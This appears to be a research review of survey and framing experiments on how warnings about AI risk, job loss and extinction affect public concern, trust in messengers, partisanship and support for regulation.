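Respondents in the MaxDiff test were predicting their own behaviour. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues gave people a real petition to sign. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, randomly assigning each to read one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, or none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised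 to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and the balanced one combined the two.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, far too large a difference to be chance, but had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition on Change.org. The other two statements lowered willingness to sign, by 3 and 3.5 points. According to the paper's subtitle, politicizing AI reduces mobilization potential. That matches the results for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not for the pessimistic one, which is closest to what campaigners would use.

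Stated willingness was also a poor guide to action. Around 43% of respondents said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did, or one in 14 of those who had said yes. Part of the drop occurred because the polling company allowed the petition link only at the very end of the survey. Even so, such a large drop is a reason to doubt any ranking based on what people say would make them act.

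In December 2024 and January 2025, a couple of months after their first survey, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again, which hardly anyone else in this field has done. The share of people who wanted politicians to intervene no longer differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.80, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large 80% of the time). With roughly 750 people in each group, chance can move the gap between two groups by about 5 points in either direction. The researchers could therefore easily have missed a remaining effect of 3 points, but the full 6.7-point effect probably hadn't lasted.

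The researchers suggest two reasons why the effect faded. First, Donald Trump won the American election and the German government fell between the surveys, so people had other things to think about. Second, earlier research suggests that putting people in a certain frame of mind has a shorter effect than giving them new information. If so, a warning that teaches people something new about AI might have a longer effect than these statements did, but nobody has tested this.

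Seismic's focus groups may help explain why job warnings didn't lead to signatures. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues report this even though it weakens their case that jobs are the best theme for mobilising people.

People may also be reluctant to support a vague demand. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that participants who mistrusted bureaucracy were more open to specific interventions than to "more regulation" in general. Liberals liked the specific interventions too, but some doubted that companies would obey or that the government could competently enforce them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

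Optimistic messages about AI also change attitudes. The optimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment lowered by 2.6 points the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how 2,142 Americans responded to messages about AI's environmental effects. Reading a positive message reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies for adopting AI. In most experiments respondents read only one side, but voters who hear a warning will probably also hear the industry's reply.

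### What one argument about extinction does

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gives some idea of the effect such replies can have. For it, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, said how compelling they found it, and gave a second estimate. One of the eleven was a control, which was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

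In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. If people had changed their answers at random, a gap this large between rises and falls would occur about 6 or 7 times in 100. For the ten genuine arguments, the average estimate rose only slightly, by "about 1.3%". AI Impacts doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the first estimate. The average first estimate across the polls was 24%, so the average would have risen to about 25.3% if it means percentage points, or 24.3% if it means a proportion.

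In the first poll, though, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. AI Impacts thinks this happened because that poll listed counterarguments under each argument. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* shows what these looked like. For instance, it counters the argument that people will build capable AI systems with bad goals by pointing out that AI may not tend to have bad goals at all. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, the estimates rose overall.

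The explanation is plausible, but AI Impacts compared separate polls instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not, and the first poll was very small. A reader suggested answering each counterargument. Soares did this at Harvard, and Kestin and Soares found that the average estimate still rose, but he had a willing audience and much more time than a survey allows.

The result for the music argument is the most discouraging. It did better at raising estimates than two genuine arguments, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate of the danger from 26% to 0%. Much of the movement in these polls was evidently noise. Estimates changed much more often when people entered them with a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

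The argument from expert opinion did worst, which is surprising because campaigners use it so often. A reader pointed out that the text gave 5% as an example of how likely experts think extinction is, but half the respondents had started at 11% or higher. Those respondents may have lowered their estimates to be closer to the experts'.

Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports much stronger results from a pilot study of 100 people. Each person read one of four texts about catastrophic risks from AI and answered two questions, taking three minutes on average. 79% said they were more concerned, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. A story about people gradually losing control of AI did best and an explanation of how machines take goals literally did worst, but the differences between the four texts could easily be due to chance.

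Wilson's method can't establish that short texts can change people's concern, though he calls this a definitive finding. He never measured what people thought beforehand and had no control group. He asked them whether the reading had changed their concern, which invites people to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned", and the other two were "no change" and "less concerned". A fifth of the participants were his friends and family, who had more reason than strangers to please him.

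The gap between Wilson's 79% and AI Impacts' 20% comes largely from what counted as a change:

| Study | What counted as a change | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | People said the text had changed their concern | 79% | 2% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 | AI entered or rose on a person's list of three likely causes of extinction | 40% on average | Not counted |
| Kestin and Soares | People chose a different range of probabilities after a talk | 33% | 7% |
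| AI Impacts | People gave a different probability after one argument | 20% | 15% |

The figures don't show that Wilson wrote better texts than AI Impacts. If AI Impacts had asked its respondents whether they felt more concerned, most might also have said yes.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment Johanna ran for an Oxford master's degree. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, including a control group. The other three groups read an article explaining how AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version focused on the dangers, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

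The frightening article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, though the difference could be chance. Its readers were more likely to think that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible.

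Johanna warns that she tested too many things and had little experience. She also used only one article for each tone, so something other than fear or hope may account for the differences. Her finding that a warning about catastrophe increased support for regulation can be true alongside the MaxDiff ranking, even though the ranking might make it seem impossible. She compared the frightening article with no article, while the ranking compared sentences about existential risk with sentences about jobs, and the sentences about jobs did better.

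*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. The experiment includes a set of alarming "Doomsday" articles to check that a single reading session can produce a detectable change at all. The researchers chose these articles because work by Palm and colleagues (2025) suggested that a focus on risk can shape how people see AI.

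In 2023 Nik Samoylov, who founded the Campaign for AI Safety, was testing billboards and longer arguments on survey respondents for a planned handbook on communicating existential risk. He also ran a trial radio advert in Cairns, Australia, and noticed that it had to mention AI in several places because some people would tune in halfway through.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

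Some critics object to talk of extinction even if it persuades people, because they think it draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. A Nature editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. An experiment can test the objection's claim that people who hear about extinction will worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

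Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments with 10,800 people in total. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the data.

One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. People then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

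The table shows how far the headlines about existential risk moved the average answer compared with the control group. Figures in bold remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
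| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of them were true, about three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level.

Only one figure in the bottom three rows is negative, whereas all of them should be if reading about extinction distracted people from present harms. That figure comes from May, when people who had read about extinction expected the impact of immediate harms to be 0.42 points smaller on the ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051), and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Judging by the p-value that Hoes and Gilardi report, the June result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. In February, the headlines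 about extinction made people more inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm.

The experiments therefore give good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make individuals care much less about present harms. They also show that the direct effect is modest. An average rise of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale is what would result if, for example, one person in four moved up one step and the rest didn't change. When Hoes and Gilardi measured the same belief on a ten-point scale in June, the rise of 0.31 was no longer significant after adjustment.

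The paper's title makes a stronger claim than Hoes did in a University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present problems. Her statement is the better summary, because people in the study could rate both dangers as serious. A minister with one bill to introduce, or a foundation with one grant to give, has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and institutions' agendas.

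No experiment has tested whether talk of extinction distracts ministers or foundations from AI's present harms, so critics and defenders of such talk have to argue about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the critics' argument step by step. For example, talk of extinction may be a result of the investment that followed ChatGPT rather than its cause. Even if the talk did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the money distracted anyone from present harms. That is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't prove that no institution was distracted.

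### Why extinction may come last

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons to expect messages about extinction to fail. They took all three from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these reasons apply to AI.

The first is that people avoid thinking about death. Terror management theory, which psychologists have developed since the 1980s, holds that reminders of death make people defensive, so they play down the message and cling to their existing beliefs. If this were the main response to warnings about AI, Johanna's frightening article should have lowered people's ratings of the danger, but it raised them. Her readers did find it less credible than the hopeful one, which might be a mild form of this defensiveness. The theory could still explain why people scroll past such articles at home, but it is less helpful in explaining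 the MaxDiff ranking, because respondents had to consider whichever messages they were shown.

The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can handle tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every four months. After two years it can handle 64-hour tasks. Someone who expects it to gain one hour every four months would predict seven-hour tasks. Psychologists have found this mistake even in highly educated people, but none of these experiments tested whether correcting it makes a warning about AI more convincing. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they rejected the 2023 extinction statement, about a fifth said that AI wasn't a threat yet. Underestimating exponential growth could explain that answer, but someone can also understand doubling and doubt that AI will keep improving at that rate.

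The third reason is that extinction by AI has no connection to anyone's own life. Trippenbach and colleagues mainly cite memory research showing that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, but people may remember a message without acting on it. Research on AI supports this explanation more than the other two, though the results are mixed.

Engagious found that the claim "AI is making people dumber" did poorly because users didn't think it was making *them* dumber. "AI is dehumanizing", which replaced it in the next round, did much better. In an experiment cited by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of AI performing the most common task in their own occupation. The videos affected the workers' support for AI regulation and a tax on automation.

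But Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement made people want politicians to intervene without making them more worried about losing their own jobs. Participants seem to have been thinking of society as a whole. Seismic's research identified a group it calls World Guardians, who vote and sign petitions. They are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, but they don't feel that their own jobs are especially vulnerable. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this group as one of the easiest to mobilise, which seems inconsistent with their claim that people need a personal connection.

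A simpler explanation for the ranking is that people think extinction would be terrible but probably won't happen, so they can sensibly pick a message about jobs. This explanation doesn't depend on fear of death or trouble with arithmetic. Hoes and Gilardi's respondents thought existential risks much less likely than immediate harms, but rated the two similarly for impact.

If this is right, campaigners should spend less time describing how bad extinction would be and more time explaining how it could happen. AI Impacts' results weakly support this. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a new kind of agent did less well. But only about 45 people saw each argument, so the ranking may be due to chance.

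### Would worry about jobs lead to rules on superintelligence?

If campaigners follow the ranking and persuade voters that AI threatens their jobs, those voters may ask for higher unemployment benefits, a tax on robots or money for retraining. None of these policies would stop a company from building a superintelligence it can't control, and neither would sharing out the profits of automation generously.

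Trippenbach and colleagues hope that separate concerns about AI will merge into a lasting agenda, as air quality, wildlife and energy security did when people came to see them as parts of "the environment". A campaign prompted by the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers. A government with such laws and inspectors could then use them against catastrophic dangers too.

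Search data give this some support. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. They rose in late August 2025, as did searches for "AI suicide", when newspapers covered the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. But these data can't show what kind of regulation people had in mind. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots or content warnings, which could calm the public without giving regulators any power over the most advanced systems. They also warn that such a campaign could provoke the industry into dismissing AI risk as a moral panic.

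Battiston and colleagues' results suggest that worry about jobs doesn't by itself lead people to support any particular policy. Their respondents could choose any number of nine policies. Reading a statement slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts whether the statement was pessimistic, balanced or optimistic. Support for taxing robots was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one, but such a tax would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

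None of these experiments measured whether people who had read about jobs wanted limits on superintelligence. Researchers could easily test this by randomly giving people a warning about jobs, a warning about extinction or an unrelated text, then asking everyone about specific rules for the most powerful systems, and asking again two months later.

For now, campaigners can warn about both extinction and present harms, since Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. But they need to name a rule that would help with both. Compulsory testing before release is one candidate, and Engagious' participants preferred specific measures of this kind to "more regulation".

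## Which messengers people believe

The framing experiments mostly varied the wording of a warning and did not name the speaker, but a campaigner also has to choose who speaks. It helps to know whom people say they trust on AI, whose name on a warning changes how they answer, and who can reach people that others can't. These need not be the same person. A famous professor could rank first in trust polls but change few minds, because her listeners already knew her views. A parish priest, whom pollsters would not ask about, could be the only person in town able to get forty people to think about AI for ten minutes.

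### Whom people say they trust

In October 2025 the public relations company Edelman asked about 1,000 people in each of five countries whom they trusted to tell them the truth about generative AI. The table, from Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), shows the percentage who chose one of the top four points on a nine-point scale.

| Messenger | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
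|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My friends and family | 71 | 71 | 60 | 69 | 88 |
| Someone like me | 68 | 68 | 62 | 78 | 87 |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 53 | 60 | 55 | 72 | 87 |
| My CEO (employees only) | 50 | 52 | 46 | 67 | 83 |
| CEOs | 27 | 32 | 33 | 54 | 83 |
| Government leaders | 24 | 28 | 29 | 38 | not asked |

Americans trusted scientists about twice as much as chief executives in general, but they trusted their own chief executive almost as much as scientists. People evidently trust a group less than a member of it they know.

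Edelman's question covered the heads of all companies. A Morning Consult poll of 1,501 American adults from May 2026 asked about the heads of AI companies specifically. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) summarises the results. Asked whom they trusted to make decisions about AI, 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", 41% trusted state governments and 36% trusted Congress. Only 13% trusted AI chief executives "a lot", and 34% trusted them "not at all". The summary omits how many trusted the executives "some", so their combined total could be anywhere from 13% to 54%. AI companies including Anthropic and Microsoft sponsor the Network's annual gala, but these results are unfavourable to them.

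Distrust of AI companies is common outside America too. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in Seismic's five-country survey of June 2025, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. This distrust helps campaigners who want rules for the companies, but it hurts executives who warn about their own products, because people who distrust them have a reason to take the warning for marketing.

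Pollsters have asked less about journalists and online creators, and mostly about trust in general. In a 28-country survey, Edelman (2026) found that 48% of people with what it calls an insular mindset, a reluctance to trust people unlike themselves, trusted journalists to do what is right. In a TD Bank survey covered in Media Minute's *In AI We Trust?*, 58% of Americans trusted the news for honest and reliable information and 37% trusted social media influencers. The influencer figure probably understates how much viewers trust the creators they choose to follow, because it measures opinion of influencers as a class. Someone who distrusts influencers in general may still believe one he has watched for five years.

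Edelman concludes from its table that companies should speak through peers, but another poll suggests a limit to this advice. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 American adults on subjects beyond AI, 49% said they would be very or extremely likely to accept information as true if scientists had verified it. The share was 17% if the media had verified it, and 12% if their friends and family thought it was true.

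Both polls can be right, because people may trust a friend or relative to be honest about AI without thinking that person knows anything about it. Friends and relatives may therefore be better at getting someone to listen to a scientist than at replacing the scientist as a source of information.

People who put little stock in science also worry about AI. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) divided 2,519 Americans into three groups by how far they accepted science as a source of knowledge and guidance for society. In the group that accepted it least, 53% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% in the middle group and 48% in the group that accepted it most. Another professor may be a poor choice of speaker for the group that accepts science least, even though scientists lead the national polls.

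In the Washington AI Network poll, people who use AI heavily trusted an AI chief executive's judgement on regulation over their member of Congress's by 44% to 34%. The public as a whole preferred Congress by 34% to 26%, with 40% unsure. A programmer who uses Claude all day might therefore give more weight to a warning from Amodei than to the same warning from a senator.

### Whose name changes the answer

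An experiment could show whether a trusted person changes minds, which trust polls can't. The researcher would give every participant the same warning about AI, randomly attributed to a computer scientist, the head of an AI company, a politician of the participant's own party, a religious leader or nobody. Any difference between the groups' views beyond chance must then come from the attribution.

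Researchers seem to have run few such experiments on AI risk, if any. One of the closest is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey that randomly gave AI experts one of four passages. Three were by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, with Joy's taken from his essay and Aschenbrenner's from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid forecast. The fourth, a *WIRED* article that avoided existential risk, was the baseline. The passages differed in argument and style as well as author, so if Russell's did better than Aschenbrenner's, readers might have respected Russell more or found his explanation clearer.

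Scientists rank high in surveys of trust, but the argument from expert opinion did worst in AI Impacts' polls. This suggests that people may not be persuaded by the messengers they trust, though the argument may have done badly because it included a low estimate of the risk.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers told some respondents about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans. The two versions differed only or almost only in the party named. One outcome was support for an immediate, temporary ban on developing and using powerful AI. In one group of 1,477 people, who on average liked Republicans far more than Democrats, about 41% supported the ban. The experiment tests how people react to who misuses AI, which may differ from how they react to who warns about it.

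Evidence on other subjects can only serve as an analogy for warnings about AI. Political scientists study party cues, which are signals of a party's position that voters use to form their own opinions. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes a 2016 experiment by Mullinix in which people read about a policy with no party endorsement, with the endorsements they would expect, or with the parties' positions reversed. The reversed version is the most informative because if Republicans support a policy their party normally opposes once they read that the party backs it, they are following the party rather than the content.

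Ma and Miles (2025), in *Uncertain Signals*, used a similar method in two survey experiments, randomly varying the parties' positions on a hypothetical free trade agreement. Trade may be a closer parallel to AI than taxes are, because few voters have a settled view of a particular trade deal or of a licence for training large models.

Party cues generally shift people's opinions, especially on subjects they have thought little about. But the size of the effect varies so much with the subject and the study design that estimates from studies of taxes or trade can't be applied to AI.

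Testing this on AI would be affordable. A researcher would need roughly 1,570 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in support for a policy between two names, if about half of people support it. A test with four names and an unsigned version would need about 7,850 people, fewer than the 10,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction. Detecting the same difference separately among Democrats and Republicans would take about twice as many.

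### Too many technical men?

In 2023, a reader of Rethink Priorities' study of people who rejected the extinction statement suspected that many people answer such questions by asking whether people like them are worried about AI. If so, he thought, it was a problem that nerdy white men like himself did most of the talking.

Rethink Priorities replied that its surveys seemed to conflict with this, because women supported a pause and regulation more than men did and were more inclined to expect harm from AI. Later polls also find women more worried. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 44% of American women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI in March 2026.

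Male messengers have not stopped women from worrying about AI, but women might have worried more if they had heard some of the warnings from other women. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of women and 50% of men support a pause after years of hearing men argue for it, and that 66% of women would support it if they had heard half of those arguments from women. A pollster would find support 10 points higher among women and see no problem, even though the choice of speakers had reduced women's support by 6 points. Comparing women's views with men's can't rule out such an effect, because the comparison doesn't vary the speaker.

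Women may also have learned to worry about AI from other people. A mother who fears what chatbots will do to her children may have heard about the danger from another mother and never have come across Yudkowsky. The reader's complaint also covered more than sex. A male lorry driver may feel he has as little in common with an AI researcher as a female nurse does. Someone who agrees with the researcher in a poll may still not want to join his movement, and the polls Rethink Priorities cited measured only attitudes.

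Rethink Priorities left the question open and said that an experiment on different messengers would be interesting and fairly easy to run. Until somebody runs one, the best support for the complaint is that Americans trusted "someone like me" more than scientists in Edelman's poll. That support is weak, because respondents decided for themselves what "like me" meant, and many may have been thinking of politics, work or religion. Replacing technical speakers could backfire because people trust scientists partly for their technical knowledge, so adding other speakers carries less risk.

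### Reaching people who aren't looking for a warning

*Messages, frames and messengers*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a climate communicator, proposes work on AI safety modelled on Climate Outreach. This British charity surveyed 10,385 people and divided the public into seven groups by their values. It studies what moves each group and whom they trust, shares the results for free and trains people to use them. According to the post, nobody trains clinicians, religious leaders and other trusted non-experts to talk about AI safety with sceptical adults who aren't looking for information about it. The writer calls this an outsider's view and used AI to combine two directories of the field, so the search may have missed someone who does.

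There are reasons to think such people could help. Trippenbach and colleagues point to research going back to the 1940s in which voters took their lead mainly from influential people they met in person. In Edelman's 2026 survey, 70% of people had the insular mindset described above, and 61% of that group trusted their neighbours. A doctor or pastor has often known her audience for years, and they come to her for other reasons, so she can reach them without a headline or a recommendation algorithm.

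A doctor who warns people about AI may not know enough to answer their follow-up questions, and a patient who trusts her about his heart has no particular reason to trust her about superintelligence. Religious leaders with much larger audiences have the same problem. An NBC News poll cited in The Blaze's *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason* found that registered voters' positive views of Pope Leo exceeded negative ones by 34 points, while negative views of AI exceeded positive ones by 20. This suggests that many Americans would listen to the pope, but the poll didn't measure whether they would believe him about AI.

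### What parties do to a warning

American voters in both parties worry about AI, but they differ on how much and what the government should do. The last row of the table comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society (Eom and colleagues, October 2025) | 49% | 47% |
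| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University, March 2026) | 49% | 28% |
| Very or somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University, March 2026) | 89% | 78% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% |

The question wording differs from row to row, so the table doesn't show that a gap opened over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a gap of 24 points in February and March, compared with 22 in the summer.

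The 58% is surprising because a Republican White House had spent more than a year trying to reduce limits on AI. If voters simply adopted their leaders' views, most Republicans would have said that the government had done enough or too much. Perhaps party leaders have little influence on voters' views of AI, or perhaps many Republicans hadn't noticed where their party stood, in which case the majority could shrink once they do. The survey ended in July, two months before Trump publicly rejected a slowdown.

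Some signs suggest that opinion on AI is already dividing by party. Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2026). In a poll published in May 2026, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. The change coincided with a new administration that favours AI, but the timing alone can't show that Republicans were following the president.

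Legislators may divide before voters do. *How new issues become polarized* draws on a survey of American state legislators and a study of how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed laws on AI. At first legislators compromised fairly easily, because neither party was identified with the subject and both listened to non-partisan experts. Compromise became harder as AI became linked to subjects on which the parties already disagreed. The choice of messenger can speed up this division. A union leader who warns about AI and jobs brings members and money, but some Republicans will take the warning as part of an old argument about labour.

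A coalition across party lines, such as the one behind the 2025 superintelligence statement, gives both sides someone they recognise and has a better chance of surviving an election. It is also harder to attack in some ways. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that super PACs backed by technology companies and Trump's allies accuse safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. That accusation is harder to make against Steve Bannon, who signed the statement.

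Signatories from opposing parties can also cancel each other out. If Bannon's signature wins over some Republicans but puts off as many Democrats, and Susan Rice's does the reverse, signing together may leave support unchanged. They might still help by showing that the cause belongs to neither party, but nobody has measured either effect. Broad coalitions also tend to agree on vague demands, as they did in the open letters.

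Campaigners who can't hold a cross-party coalition together may settle for the support of one party. A party that adopts a cause can give it staff, money and time in the legislature, and can pass a law when it governs. But the other party's voters then have a partisan reason to oppose the cause, and the next government may repeal the law. Scientists could also lose credibility. Eom and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats already differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, so Republicans who come to see AI risk as a Democratic issue may discount warnings from Hinton as well as those from Bernie Sanders.

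Sanders's Senate briefing in September 2026 ran that risk. The most useful person in the audience for the campaigners may have been John Kennedy, the only Republican, because he can repeat the warning to colleagues who would not accept it from Sanders.

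## Whether public opinion moved, and whether the warnings moved it

Americans worry about AI more than they did in 2021. But in spring 2026 they were no more worried that it would end the human race than they had been three years earlier, even though the extinction statement, a bestselling book, the superintelligence statement and many videos had come out in between.

Only a survey that repeats the same question can show changes in public opinion, but Our World in Data points out that most surveys on AI measure opinion at a single point in time. Nearly all the repeated questions below come from surveys of Americans, so they show little about opinion elsewhere.

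### How big a change counts

Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people in March and a different 1,000 in September, and about half of each group is worried about AI. The standard error of each result, the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. The difference between the polls contains both errors, so its standard error is √(1.58² + 1.58²), or 2.24 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, a change must be at least 1.96 times that, or 4.4 points. A rise from 48% to 51% could easily be due to chance, but a rise to 54% probably isn't.

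The change between two real polls usually has to be bigger than this, because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample resemble the population, which makes the result less precise. YouGov (2026) reported a margin of error of 3.8 points for a poll of 1,099 people, while the simple formula, which ignores weighting, gives 3.0. Two such polls have to differ by about 5.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Even if opinion hasn't changed, about one in 20 comparisons will show a difference that large.

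### What moved and what didn't

Pew Research Center has run the longest polling series, asking since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares several years of answers on whether AI does more harm than good. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 people how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and has repeated the question since.

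The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked mostly the same people the same question about regulation twice in 2026. The table has only one measurement of salience, which comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

| Kind of opinion | Answer counted | Earliest | In between | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General concern | More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021) | 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
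| General concern | AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Extinction risk | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023) | 36% (late 2024) | 45% (spring 2026) |
| Support for regulation | Government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% (February–March 2026) | – | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Salience | AI is one of my top two issues (Jain) | – | – | 6% (May–June 2026) |

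Pew's figure for concern about AI rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, far more than sampling error would explain, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The total held steady while concern rose among adults under 30, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, and fell among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% to 47%.

Other pollsters found that opinion became more negative again in 2025. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), and was 46% the following spring. In a Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, 55% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). Pew's results may not show this change, because someone who was already more concerned than excited would give the same answer after becoming angry.

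Concern about extinction fell and then recovered. The first reading came five days after the March 2023 pause letter, so the letter may already have raised concern. If it did, the effect didn't last. Concern was at 43% in November 2023, after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, according to YouGov, and at 36% a year later, according to MarketingProfs.

The recovery began too early for the book or the superintelligence statement to have caused it. Concern rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, slightly more than chance would explain, but the book came out in September and the statement in October. By spring 2026 concern had risen only another 2 points. That increase could be chance, although polls of this size could also have missed a real rise of several points.

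"Concerned" is also a vague word. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still be somewhat concerned about it because it would be so terrible. Jain reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that asked about likelihood instead, and 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

Few of those voters treated AI as a priority. A quarter of the whole sample thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, while only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. This means about 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes the 7% very rough, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone evidently did little to make people rank it above other issues. They may have thought extinction was a long way off, or that no politician could do anything about it. Some may have ticked "likely" without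 much thought.

Support for regulation was high before most of the warnings reached the public. In April 2023, 70% of Americans wanted a federal agency for AI, and in spring 2026 YouGov found that 75% wanted more regulation. The questions differed, so the 5-point gap doesn't show a rise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 2.5-point increase in 2026, which is well within the survey's margin of error.

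### What people searched for

People who see a warning may look it up. Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends, which tracks the popularity of search terms, to compare worldwide searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out. The Bletchley summit that November had little effect on them. Interest grew somewhat over the four years, but from a very low base. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute a smaller peak in August 2025 to a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide" after reports of Adam Raine's death.

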